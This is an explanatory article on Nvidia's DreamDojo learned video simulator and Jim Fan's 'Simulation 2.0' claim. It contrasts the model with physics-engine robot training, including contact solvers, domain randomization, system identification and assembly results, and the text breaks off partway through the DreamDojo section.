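# Jim Fan's "Simulation 2.0" claim for Nvidia's DreamDojo: learned video simulators and physics engines in robot training

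## What did Jim Fan claim when he called DreamDojo "Simulation 2.0"?

DreamDojo is an AI model for robotics that the chip company Nvidia released in February 2026. Given a camera image and a series of motor commands for a robot, it generates video of what would happen if the robot carried them out. Robot engineers have long used physics engines for this purpose, which compute motion and contact from equations after someone enters the objects' shapes, masses and friction. DreamDojo replaces these equations with a neural network trained on about 44,000 hours of first-person video of people handling things, plus a smaller set of recordings from the robot in question.

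Jim Fan calls this "Simulation 2.0". Fan is a director of AI at Nvidia, runs its research group for robots and other embodied AI, and leads DreamDojo with Yuke Zhu and Joel Jang. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports Fan's claim that the model needs "no engine, no meshes, no hand-authored dynamics". (A mesh is the net of small polygons that describes an object's surface in 3D software, and the dynamics are the rules for how things move.) In the same announcement, Fan argues that the model is useful because learning on real robots is slow, limited by time, wear, safety and resets.

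*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), posted on 9 February, describes the model in full. On 18 February, Gao and colleagues released the training code, the trained weights in two sizes (2 billion and 14 billion parameters), the recordings for adapting the model to the GR-1 humanoid robot, and the evaluation sets. The code carries the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, while the weights carry Nvidia's own Open Model License. After that release, they still listed the code for controlling a robot inside the model as forthcoming, along with the code for distillation, which means training a faster model to imitate the slow original. Neither their list of releases nor Fan's includes the main video collection, 43,827 hours that the team gathered through crowdsourcing. An outside lab can therefore run DreamDojo and adapt it to a new robot, but it cannot repeat the original training from the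 published material.

### A robot arm and a bag of fruit

A robot arm that packs fruit into a bag might have a camera pointing down at the table. Many times a second, a program turns the camera image and the readings from the arm's joints into motor commands. Roboticists call this program the policy, and it is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one continuous run of the policy, from fruit on the table to a full bag or a failure, such as a dropped orange. To find out how good the policy is, an engineer can do a hundred rollouts and count the full bags, which is the simplest form of policy evaluation.

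One common way to train the policy is teleoperation. A person controls the arm remotely and fills the bag a few hundred times, and the network trains on the recordings until it produces similar commands. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the policy makes its own attempts, a rule scores each one, and training shifts the network toward the commands that scored well. Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad, so a simulator is attractive because dropping an orange there does no harm.

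DreamDojo belongs to a class of programs called world models. Gao and colleagues define the kind they mean with one line of notation:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the robot's action, and sₜ₊₁ is the next state. The tilde means that the model draws the next state from a probability distribution p instead of computing a single answer. That suits a pile of oranges, which can roll in several ways after the same push. In DreamDojo the states are video frames. For example, sₜ might show the gripper around an orange, aₜ might be a command to close the gripper by a centimetre, and sₜ₊₁ might show that the gripper holds the orange or has squeezed it out onto the table.

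A physics engine roughly fits the same notation. It also takes a state and an action and returns the next state, though it usually returns a single result rather than sampling from several possible ones. Its state is a table of positions and velocities for objects that people have modelled, and it updates the table using a rule that people wrote. DreamDojo's state is a picture, and it learned its rule through training. A world model of this kind used in place of a physics engine is a learned simulator, which is what Fan's label refers to.

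### Time, wear, safety and resets

Each of Fan's four limits is easy to see at the packing table.

A real robot arm works in real time. If one attempt takes a minute and putting the fruit back takes another (made-up but plausible numbers), the arm can make 240 attempts in an eight-hour shift. Adding a second arm doubles both the number of attempts and the hardware cost.

Wear costs money because motors and grippers need replacing, and it also changes the robot. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a commentary on robot training, gives the example of a humanoid whose ankle bushing, the sleeve in which the joint turns, has lost two-tenths of a millimetre after 1,200 hours of operation. A policy trained on the robot when it was new now controls a slightly different machine.

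Safety matters most at the start of reinforcement learning, when the robot's commands are nearly random. An arm strong enough to lift a full bag can hit a person or drive its gripper into the table, so engineers have to cap its speed and force or fence it off. Those precautions limit what the arm can try.

A reset means putting the robot and the objects back in their starting positions before the next attempt. At the packing table, someone has to empty the bag, spread the fruit out again and pick up whatever fell. The work is dull, and every robot needs a person to do it, even though the robot is meant to learn by itself.

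Fan has given a rough estimate of how much these limits restrict teleoperation. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises an April 2026 talk in which he said that a robot can in theory record 24 hours of data a day, but that in practice it is "more like 3 hours per robot per day". Humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* reports the same figures from another of his 2026 talks. Fan cites no measurement in either account, so the three hours are best taken as a practitioner's estimate. The figure still explains the appeal of human video, because at that rate a single robot would need about 41 years to record as many hours as DreamDojo's training video contains. This comparison somewhat overstates the video's value, since an hour of a person packing fruit lacks the motor commands that an hour of teleoperation records.

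The four limits are reasons to prefer a simulator to a real robot, but they cannot by themselves show that DreamDojo is an advance on physics engines, which are already simulators. Nothing wears out inside a physics engine, nobody gets hurt, and a reset takes one instruction. Fan has made this case for physics engines himself. In a May 2025 talk, which Walturn's *The Quiet Revolution* summarises, he described 10,000 simulated humanoids practising at once on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia sells. They fitted what would have been years of walking practice into two hours. Whether DreamDojo is an advance depends on the other half of the announcement, that it has no engine or meshes. Somebody has to build the packing table inside a physics engine, including a soft bag that folds and sags, and a learned simulator would spare them that work.

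### Where the label came from

The numbering goes back at least to that 2025 talk, and the thinking behind it is a little older. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab*, Fan described a strategy for training robots on internet data, simulation data and recordings from real robots. He still used "simulation" to mean physics engines, and he counted internet video separately.

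By May 2025 the two had begun to merge. In the talk, recorded as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), Fan described simulation as moving from "digital twins" to "digital cousins" and then to "digital nomads". A digital twin is an exact copy of the robot and its surroundings, with every door and drawer built by hand. In Walturn's summary, this is what "Simulation 1.0" refers to. For the packing arm, it would be a replica of that particular table, bag and oranges. A digital cousin is a less exact copy, in which generative AI supplies some of the objects and layouts and a conventional simulator still does the rest. An engineer gets a thousand plausible tables instead of one. With digital nomads, a video diffusion model, a network that produces video by removing noise step by step, generates the whole scene from what it learned in training.

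Nvidia took a step in that direction with GR00T-Dreams, a system developed under Fan. According to The Decoder, it starts from a single image, generates video of a robot doing a new task, and then extracts the actions from the video to use as training data. This is useful, but it is the reverse of simulation. GR00T-Dreams can generate a video of an arm packing an orange and infer the motions in it. DreamDojo takes the motions a particular policy has chosen and shows their results, which GR00T-Dreams cannot do.

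Fan's talks suggest that he meant Simulation 2.0 to work alongside 1.0, although the version number implies a replacement. He described the digital cousin as a hybrid in which you "generate parts of it and then delegate the rest to the classical graphics pipeline". According to Sugi, he presented two ways of making practice environments in April 2026. In one, a phone scan of a real place becomes a 3D scene with objects that a robot can handle, and a conventional simulator runs endless variations on it. The other is DreamDojo. The training set-up he sketched used both, along with a few real robots. In an interview write-up, Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks*, he argues that a policy should not depend on whether its data came from teleoperation, simulation or a world model, which seems inconsistent with a plan to abolish any of the three.

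*Randomize, Identify, or Dream* defines "Simulation 1.0" slightly differently, as domain randomization, the practice of varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy doesn't rely on any single setting. Both definitions include physics engines in Simulation 1.0, and the commentary describes the old and new methods as complementary. Nvidia's products are consistent with that view. Nine months after DreamDojo, Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, announced version 3.0 of Isaac Lab, the company's conventional simulation software for robot training, and described simulation as a way to teach robots to align gears and connect cables.

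In April 2026, Fan claimed that the new kind of simulator changes what limits progress. "Compute now equals environment now equals data," he said. A learned simulator is a neural network, so anyone with more GPUs can run more copies of it. Each copy gives a policy another packing table to practise at, and each practice run produces data. A lab that once had to buy robot arms and hire people to pick up oranges could buy computing time instead. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the chips and has backed a startup called Reactor. Shao (2026) reported in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* that Reactor aims to supply the computing power to run such models. The weak part of Fan's claim is that environment equals data, since running more copies of a simulator that gets oranges wrong produces more wrong data.

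### Three claims in one phrase

"Simulation 2.0" bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Fan's most basic claim is that **a simulator can exist without an engine**. To support this, the video must not only look realistic but also follow the commands, including bad ones. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier video models often failed to do this. Robot recordings mostly show experts succeeding, and a model that has only seen oranges land in the bag may keep showing them land there even when the commands would have dropped them. Because DreamDojo's weights are public, other labs can test it by giving it commands that ought to fail and checking whether the video shows them failing.

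A simulator that responds to commands may still respond wrongly, so a further claim is that **its predictions are good enough to be useful**. How accurate they need to be depends on the use. Suppose two packing policies succeed in 80% and 60% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 70% and 50%. Both predictions are wrong, but they still identify the better policy. Errors matter much more in reinforcement learning. If the simulated gripper can pass through the side of the bag, a policy that trains there for long enough will probably learn to rely on this error. Fan is aware of such errors. In April, he joked that for Veo 3, Google's video generator, "if you're not looking, geometry is optional", and called the result "physics slop".

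The February paper describes using DreamDojo for live teleoperation of a simulated robot, policy evaluation, and planning, in which the robot compares the predicted results of several possible actions before it moves. It does not describe reinforcement learning inside the model, the purpose for which Fan presented DreamDojo on stage two months later.

The last claim is that **learned simulators lift the four limits**. Even an accurate simulator could fail to do this, for instance if it ran so slowly that a real arm collected attempts faster. A fair measure of the benefit also subtracts the real-robot work that the simulator itself requires. Fan describes DreamDojo's training as separating "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates". Human video can supply the first, but the second takes post-training, which is further training on recordings from the particular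 robot. While those recordings are being made, the arm moves at its ordinary speed, its joints wear, and somebody has to put the fruit back on the table.

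## How does a physics engine simulate a robot, and where does it fall short?

A physics engine advances its simulated world in steps of a few thousandths of a second. At each step it calculates the forces and updates the objects' positions and velocities. The settings in *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot for industrial safety work, are typical. The engine takes 200 steps a second and the policy issues 50 commands a second, so each command lasts four steps.

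### One time step

Suppose the packing arm is closing its gripper on an orange. The engine starts with the angle and speed of every joint, the position and velocity of the orange, and the policy's latest command. It uses the joint angles to calculate where each part of the arm is.

Next, the engine searches for contacts. Comparing every triangle of every mesh would take too long, so engines usually use simple boxes or spheres around the objects to rule out distant pairs, then examine only the remaining pairs closely. This produces a list of points where surfaces touch or slightly overlap, in this case where the two fingers meet the peel and the orange meets the table.

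The engine then has to find out how everything accelerates. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of one of the most widely used engines, gives the equation of motion:

M(q)v̇ + c(q,v) = τ + Jᵀf

This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for all the joints and loose objects at once.

- q holds the positions: the joint angles, and the place and orientation of the orange. v holds the velocities, and v̇ the accelerations, which the engine wants to know.
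- M(q) is the inertia, or how hard it is to accelerate each joint. It depends on q because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
- c(q,v) collects gravity and the forces that come from the motion itself, such as the centrifugal pull on a swinging forearm.
- τ is the force from the motors, plus any springs and damping in the joints.
- f is the force at the contacts and at any joint that has reached its limit. The matrix J converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points, and its transpose Jᵀ converts contact forces back into forces on the joints.

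The example arm in the MuJoCo documentation has 13 degrees of freedom: three for a ball joint, four for hinges and six for a loose object, which can move along three axes and turn about three. M is therefore a 13-by-13 table. Once the engine has the constraint force f, the rest is routine algebra, v̇ = M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀf − c), but "the computation of the constraint force is the hard part".

Contact forces are hard to compute because they depend on one another. When the gripper presses one orange against another, the force at each contact affects all the others, and each contact may stick, slide or separate. The traditional approach treats objects as perfectly hard, so that at any contact there is either a gap or a force, never both. With friction included, this becomes an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo relaxes the rule by letting objects overlap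 a little and letting a contact push while the surfaces are already separating. Finding the contact forces f then becomes a convex problem, which has a single lowest point to search for, and for typical robots about ten passes over the contacts get close enough to it. The drawback is that the simulated orange sinks slightly into the gripper, and an object has to lift very slightly before it can slide. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the approximation is still often more realistic than perfect hardness, since real rubber fingertips also give a little. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes the same approach in a newer engine.

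With the accelerations in hand, the engine moves time forward by a step of length h:

vₜ₊ₕ = vₜ + h·v̇ₜ
qₜ₊ₕ = qₜ + h·vₜ₊ₕ

The position update uses the new velocity, which makes the simulation more stable than using the old one would. If h is too large, a finger can end up deep inside the orange in a single step, and the correcting force may then fling the orange off the table. Making h too small adds computation with no visible gain in accuracy.

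Finally, if the policy uses a camera, the engine's renderer draws the scene from the camera's position. Drawing takes a lot of computation, so the engine often does it less frequently than the other steps. In *PRIOR* (2026), a humanoid walking project with a depth camera, the policy issues 50 commands a second but gets only 30 new images.

### The engines, and what people have to enter

The physics engine MuJoCo dates from 2012. Isaac Lab supplies robots, tasks and training code, and runs on top of a physics engine. Docca reports that users of version 3.0 can switch between Newton and Nvidia's own engine, PhysX. *FabricBench* (2026) reports that Disney Research, Google DeepMind and Nvidia started Newton as a Linux Foundation project, and that version 1.0 came out in 2026. Newton offers several solvers, the parts of an engine that compute motion. The paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes one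 of them as a complete rewrite of MuJoCo's algorithms for GPUs, so someone who trains a robot in Isaac Lab may be using MuJoCo's equations.

All of these engines need a description of the robot and its surroundings before they can simulate anything. For the packing arm, the manufacturer usually supplies a file with the meshes, masses and joint limits, but an engineer still has to describe the motors. MuJoCo's standard motor produces a force that is a linear function of the command, the joint's position and its speed. According to MuJoCo's documentation, some real motors don't behave that way. The engineer also has to specify the shape, mass and friction coefficient of the table, the bag and the oranges, and the range of positions in which they start. Reinforcement learning also needs a scoring rule.

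*Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) refers to the "immense work required to build such simulation environments" for robotic assembly, and argues that this work has drawn effort away from developing better learning algorithms. The work also continues after the simulator is first built. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe the usual cycle: engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find and correct something the simulation got wrong, and train again.

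AI agents have started to take over some of this work. Docca says that agents can set up training environments in Isaac Lab 3.0, and that MicroAGI uses them to build and calibrate simulated scenes in which a robot arm practises swapping Ethernet cables. This is Nvidia's account of its own product, and it includes no figure for the hours saved. If it is accurate, DreamDojo will have less of an advantage from not needing hand-built scenes.

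### A sliding block

Even a carefully built scene contains numbers that are slightly wrong. A block sliding across a table shows why this matters, because the equation of motion reduces to almost nothing. M is just the block's mass m. No motor drives the block, gravity has no sideways component, and the only horizontal force is friction, which is μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². So the block slows down at a rate of μg, and from a speed v it slides a distance of

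d = v²/(2μg)

At 0.5 m/s, the block slides 4.2 cm if μ is 0.3 and 3.2 cm if μ is 0.4.

Suppose a robot has to push the block and let go so that it stops on a line. An engineer sets μ = 0.3 in the simulator, and the policy learns to release the block 4.2 cm before the line. This works perfectly in simulation, but the real table has μ = 0.4, so the block stops about a centimetre short every time. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

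Domain randomization addresses the problem by changing μ at every practice attempt. If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.6, a block released at 0.5 m/s slides anywhere from 4.2 down to 2.1 cm, and no single release point suits every table. Training then favours a policy that keeps the robot's finger on the block all the way to the line, which works on any table in the range but is slower. A robot that must let go early, for example because it can't reach the line, learns a compromise that is slightly off on almost every table.

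System identification instead measures the real table. The engineer slides the block at 0.5 m/s, finds that it travels 3.2 cm, and uses μ = v²/(2gd) to get 0.4. With that value, the simulator matches the real motion, at least for this block on this table.

Repeating the slide won't determine the block's mass, because mass cancelled out of the formula. To measure the mass, the engineer needs a different experiment, such as pushing the block with a known force. The formula may also be wrong. If real friction changes with speed, a μ fitted at 0.5 m/s will be inaccurate at 1 m/s, and no single value will be right at both speeds.

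### Learning to walk in minutes

Physics engines have had their clearest success with walking. Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoids, Unitree's G1 (not the GR-1 in DreamDojo's recordings) and Booster's T1, in 15 minutes by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They randomized friction, mass and motor settings, delayed the commands, roughened the ground, and shoved the robots every five to ten seconds, or every one to three in a harder version. In a separate experiment with 16,384 parallel simulations on four larger GPUs, they trained a G1 to copy human movements, and the real robot completed a dance of more than two minutes. The evidence from real robots consists of demonstrations rather than success counts over many trials, but others have similar results. *SafeGuard ASF* reports training a G1 walking policy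 in 30 to 45 minutes on the same type of card, with 4,096 parallel simulations.

The randomization can be wide. *PRIOR* varied the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.5, the mass of each body part by 20% either way, and the load on the robot's body by up to 5 kg. A policy that stays upright across these ranges has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose properties are likely to fall within them.

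A simulated robot can also fall many times without damage. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained one simulated humanoid at a time, using a method designed to need as little practice as possible. The humanoid learned to walk in 12 to 14 minutes of simulated time and fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds until it could walk. Without the method's two main improvements, it fell more than 2,000 times. On a real robot, each fall would mean a reset and some wear. Bohlinger and Peters want to train directly on hardware to avoid the sim-to-real gap, and four-legged robots already learn to walk that way in minutes, but for humanoids the number of falls is still a strong reason to use a physics engine.

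Walking suits physics engines unusually well. The robot is the same machine every time, its manufacturer has already modelled it, and the rest of the scene is mostly ground. Just as important, if a foot slips further than expected, a walking policy can make up for it with the next step, whereas the block on the table is pushed only once.

### Measuring the robot instead of guessing

Wide randomization can do harm when the robot can't correct itself. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues tested this in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), using Unitree's four-legged Go2 with a 4.7 kg load on its back, about a third of its own weight. The robot had to jump forward 0.85 m, jump while turning 135 degrees, follow speed commands, and tilt its body to commanded angles. It had no measurement of its position in the room, so it couldn't detect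 that it was off target.

Their method, SPI-Active, starts with recordings of the real robot moving under existing policies. The simulator replays the same motor commands with many guesses for the robot's mass, balance and motor strength, in parallel on a GPU. An optimizer keeps the guesses whose simulated motion best matches the recording and tries new ones near them. Up to this point, the procedure is the same as for the sliding block, but with more unknowns.

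The active part of the method deals with unknowns like the mass of a sliding block, which can't be determined from its sliding alone. It uses the first estimates to calculate which sequence of movements would best determine the remaining unknowns. It compares sequences by their Fisher information, which is high when a small change in a parameter would cause a large change in the motion. The real robot then performs the chosen sequence, and the optimizer runs again on the new recordings. The chosen sequences contained faster movement and more hopping gaits that load the motors heavily.

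The team then trained policies in each version of the simulator and ran them on the real robot. The table gives their errors relative to those of policies trained in a simulator with the manufacturer's values, the added load and moderate randomization.

| Task | Manufacturer's values | Wide randomization | First estimates only | SPI-Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
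| Turning jump | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilting the body | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Wide randomization made the forward jump 75% worse, though it helped with tilting. With SPI-Active, the forward jump missed by only 3.6 cm. There is less evidence for humanoids. On a G1, the team ran only the first stage because it is harder to make a humanoid perform the most informative movements safely. That stage cut the error by 13%.

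In a further test, the results depended heavily on the equation used to model the motors. Real motors deliver less force than commanded when they work near their limit. When Sobanbabu and colleagues modelled this with a simple scaling factor, the forward jump got 30% worse than with no correction. A curve that levels off at high force, fitted separately for the hip, thigh and calf motors, cut the error by 45%. Someone had to think of the curve, because no amount of data would have fixed the scaling factor. The method also needs recordings from the real robot, which bring back a little of the wear and the resets that simulation was supposed to avoid.

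### When the engine itself is wrong

Randomizing μ doesn't change the formula that uses it. Each engine handles contacts and time steps in its own way, and a policy can come to depend on that. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how strong this dependence is in *PolySim*. They trained a simulated G1 to copy 14 human movements in one engine, then tested it in others. They counted a run as a failure if the robot's body parts strayed more than half a metre from their targets on average.

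A policy trained in Isaac Gym, an older Nvidia simulator, succeeded every time there, but only 32% of the time in its successor, Isaac Sim, and 23% in Genesis. A policy trained in Isaac Sim succeeded 96% of the time there and 14% in Isaac Gym. The robot and the movements were the same throughout, and the team had matched the friction, motor and mass settings as closely as they could, so the remaining difference was between the engines themselves.

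PolySim trains one policy in several engines at the same time so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one of them. Lei and colleagues used MuJoCo, an engine the policies had not trained in, as a stand-in for the real world. Training in the three other engines together gave a success rate of 56%, compared with 50% for Isaac Gym alone and 3.6% for Isaac Sim alone. The improvement they highlight, 52.8 percentage points, is over Isaac Sim. The gain over Isaac Gym, the best single engine, is 6.4 points. These comparisons did not include ordinary domain randomization. In a smaller test that did, on a single movement, the single-engine policies succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, while the three-engine policy succeeded every time.

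PolySim policies also worked on a real G1 without further training. This shows that the method transfers, but not that it transfers better than training in a single engine, because there is no matching count of single-engine failures on the real robot. Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture of engines comes closer to reality than any one of them, assuming that reality is closer to some blend of the engines than to the best single one. That seems plausible when one engine makes contacts too stiff and another makes them too soft. But if all three engines leave out the same effect, the blend will lack it too.

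### Pegs, plugs and gears

The best result of 2026 is in assembly, which is surprising because assembly consists almost entirely of contact, the part that physics engines approximate most. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained policies in Isaac Lab to push pegs into holes, then ran them on a real arm with no further training. The gap between peg and hole was 0.02 mm, well under the width of a human hair. The real arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with round pegs, 20 of 20 with hexagonal pegs, 17 of 20 with triangular pegs and 18 of 20 with L-shaped pegs.

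One policy, trained only with a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts with USB plugs, mains plugs, a power connector, a set of gears and three connectors from electric car batteries. The system was also the first to complete all 20 tasks on a standard test board, made under the supervision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under that test's rules.

The explanation is mostly that the policy receives the force on the gripper's fingers in three directions and learns to shift the peg as that force changes. Versions without this signal did much worse on the real arm, with 6 successes in 20 for the L-shaped peg. During training, Ma and colleagues varied the friction between 0.3 and 0.6, gave the policy a hole position that was typically off by a millimetre in each direction, scaled the force readings up or down at random, and removed them entirely in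 30% of attempts. A policy trained this way is unlikely to depend on the simulator's exact forces. It needs the force to change in roughly the right direction when the peg hits the rim, and a rigid-body engine seems to reproduce that well enough.

The scoring rule took careful work too. When the team tried a rule based on the peg's distance from its final position, the simulated arm put the peg down beside the hole, at almost the right height. They replaced it with a rule that gives little credit for lowering the peg until it is lined up with the hole.

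The task leaves out much of what a factory or a home would need. The peg starts in the gripper, a person guides the arm by hand to record where the hole is, and every part is rigid. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), the robot also has to pick the part up, turn it and carry it to the hole, relying on a vision system to track it. Its policies, also trained in simulation, succeeded in 10 of 10 real attempts with a gap of 10 mm, 9 of 10 at 2 mm and 6 of 10 at 0.5 mm. Across all its assembly tasks, 18 of 60 attempts failed. The robot dropped the object in eight of those and ran out of time in six, and the vision system lost track of the part in the other four. Better contact physics would help with the failures caused by contact, but not with those caused by vision.

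### Bags, soup and kitchen drawers

The packing arm's oranges are nearly rigid, so six numbers are enough to describe where each one is and which way it faces. Modelling the bag as a net of 2,000 points, a modest figure, takes 6,000 numbers, and the bag can fold over and touch itself anywhere. Thin plastic, like a cable, also strongly resists stretching but bends easily. The stiff stretching forces change quickly, so a simple solver has to take very small time steps to remain stable.

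Other materials can't be represented by a fixed mesh. Soup has no fixed shape. Dough flows slowly and then holds its form. A strawberry squashes, and cutting it makes two objects. The engine also needs values for each material's stiffness, stickiness or thickness. Manufacturers don't list these values, and a strawberry's change as it ripens.

Physics engines use a different method for each kind of material. *Alloy*, a physics engine for robot learning published in November 2026, uses MuJoCo's solver for robots and rigid objects. Cloth, soft objects and cables go to a solver that represents them as a net of points, adjusts one point at a time and remains stable with large time steps. Alloy uses the material point method for sand and pastes, and models liquids as particles. When the gripper lifts a bag, the bag also pulls on the gripper, so additional software has to pass these effects between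 the solvers within every control step. Alloy checks each simulated world for errors after every exchange, which suggests that the exchange can easily go wrong.

Much of this has become practical only recently. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), an engine for surgical robots, simulates soft tissue, fluids, and a needle and thread in many parallel scenes on GPU. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes contact detection that handles meshes with hollows, which MuJoCo's own does not. This matters in a kitchen, because an engine that fills in the hollows treats a bowl as a solid object. Docca reports that Isaac Lab can now model cables and cloth through Newton, and shows a simulated strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. In Nvidia's own test of a camera-guided robot hand, Isaac Lab with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version with PhysX.

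There is still no standard way to simulate cloth. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark that compares engines with motion-capture recordings of real objects, covers Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, and each uses a different method for cloth. Checking simulated cloth also takes more work than checking a rigid box, which has only one position to compare. The points of the simulated cloth don't line up with the markers on the real one, so GAUGE first pairs each marker with a nearby simulated point.

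Homes combine all of these problems with the work of building scenes. A kitchen drawer might hold forty tangled objects, some of them soft and some inside packets. Someone has to model each one, then model a different set for the next drawer. Domain randomization can vary the friction of everything in the drawer, but it can't add a whisk that jams the drawer shut if nobody modeled one.

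## How does DreamDojo simulate a robot without a physics engine?

DreamDojo takes one image from the robot's camera and twelve motor commands, and generates the next twelve frames of video. Gao and colleagues used roughly ten frames per second, so the twelve frames cover a little over a second of motion.

### One clip at the packing table

Suppose the gripper is just above an orange, and the policy has issued twelve commands to lower it, close it and start lifting. DreamDojo first compresses the camera image, because raw video contains too many numbers to process directly. A separate network called a tokenizer turns video frames into smaller grids of numbers, known as latent frames. A 13-frame clip becomes four latent frames. The first represents the starting image, and the other three each represent four consecutive frames that DreamDojo has yet to generate.

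Those three start as random noise. The main network removes the noise in 35 steps, guided by the starting image and the commands. The tokenizer then turns the result into video at 640 by 480 pixels. The policy receives the last frame as if a camera had taken it and issues more commands. The same frame becomes the starting image of the next clip.

In the notation sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ), sₜ is the starting image, aₜ is the block of twelve commands, and sₜ₊₁ is the clip that follows. The tilde means that the clip is drawn at random from the distribution p, and the random noise determines which clip is drawn. Given the same image and commands, the orange may end up in the gripper with one batch of noise and roll away with another.

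The full model starts each new clip from only the last frame of the previous one. Unlike the state inside a physics engine, a single frame contains no velocities, so if the orange is rolling when one clip ends, the next clip starts with no record of its speed. If the gripper hides the orange in that frame, the full model cannot recover it, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their faster, distilled version uses the last 12 frames, which lets it recover hidden objects and should also help it preserve the speed of moving ones.

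DreamDojo also outputs less than a physics engine does. It returns video from one camera, without joint angles or contact forces. When Gao and colleagues ran a fruit-packing policy inside it, they used a version that needs only one camera view. The peg-inserting policies that Ma and colleagues trained in Isaac Lab could not run in DreamDojo because they relied on the force at the gripper's fingers.

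### How noise becomes video

DreamDojo's main network is Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video generator that Nvidia described in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). It is a diffusion model trained with flow matching. Gao and colleagues started from its trained weights, so the network could already produce plausible video before DreamDojo's own training began.

Take a real video x, in compressed form, and a grid of random noise ε of the same size. Mix them:

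x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε

Here σ is the noise level, which runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). As σ rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from x to ε, and its velocity along that line is

v = ε − x

The network u receives the mixture, the noise level and the conditions c, which in DreamDojo are the starting image and the actions. Its task is to output the velocity. Training reduces the squared error, averaged (E) over many videos, noise samples and noise levels:

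L_flow = E‖u(x_σ, σ, c) − v‖²

Suppose the true value of one number in the grid is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway between them, at σ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2, and the correct output is the velocity, −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Generating video goes from the noise back to the clean value, so the velocity is subtracted from the noise, giving −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8.

DreamDojo can't get from pure noise to an exact prediction in one step, because the noise doesn't indicate which future to generate. At that point, the output with the lowest squared error is an average over all the possible futures. If an orange could end up in the gripper or on the floor, that average shows a faint smear in both places. So DreamDojo moves a small part of the way, computes a new velocity and repeats. After a few steps, the mixture is already closer to one outcome, and the later steps sharpen it.

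This loss has no terms for momentum, contact or gravity. If the network draws an orange passing through the side of the bag, the penalty depends only on how far the compressed picture differs from the real recording. A physics engine has an explicit rule that pushes overlapping objects apart, whereas DreamDojo only tends to draw what its training videos showed, and in those videos oranges didn't pass through the plastic.

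### Feeding in the motor commands

Cosmos-Predict2.5 normally takes its instructions as text. Gao and colleagues left the text prompt empty and added a small network for actions. The generator already used a signal based on the noise level to scale and shift the numbers inside each of its blocks, and they added the action network's output to that signal. They started training with the action network's last layer set to zero, so that the actions had no effect at first and the generator kept its existing abilities.

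DreamDojo also converts the absolute joint positions common in robot recordings into relative actions. These are measured from the robot's pose at the start of each latent frame, which covers four commands. If the elbow starts at 40 degrees and the next commands are 41, 42, 43 and 44, the relative actions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The same motion starting from 80 degrees gives the same four numbers, so the network can apply what it learned on one side of the table to the other.

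The commands then go in as chunks of four, each to the latent frame that covers the same four moments. Giving every latent frame all twelve commands would be simpler, but the network could then wrongly infer an action's success from the commands that follow it. In recordings of experts, a lift almost always follows a good grip, so a network that receives the lift command while generating the grip can infer that the grip succeeded. With chunks, the latent frame that shows the grip receives only the commands for the grip. The separation isn't complete, because the full model generates all the latent frames of a clip together and information can still flow back from later ones. Even so, chunking clearly improved predictions when Gao and colleagues tested it.

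Their last change is an extra term in the loss, which compares neighbouring latent frames:

L_temporal = E Σᵢ ‖(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) − (vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ)‖²

Here zᵢ is the network's output for latent frame i, and vᵢ is the correct velocity. Rearranged, each term is the error in one frame minus the error in the frame before it. Suppose the errors in two frames are 1 and 1, as when an orange is slightly too bright throughout. The flow loss, ignoring the averaging, is 1² + 1² = 2, and the temporal loss is 0. If the errors are 1 and −1, as when the orange flickers, the flow loss is still 2 but the temporal loss is 4. DreamDojo trains on

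L = L_flow + 0.1 · L_temporal

so the flicker costs 2.4 and the steady tint costs 2. The extra term makes errors in motion more expensive than errors in appearance, which is a sensible priority for a simulator.

### Learning from video that has no commands

All of this requires action data, which a video of a person bagging fruit doesn't include. A simulator needs to predict the result of a particular action, such as closing a gripper two centimetres to the left of an orange. If Gao and colleagues had trained the network to continue such videos from their first frame alone, it would have learned what people usually do with oranges instead.

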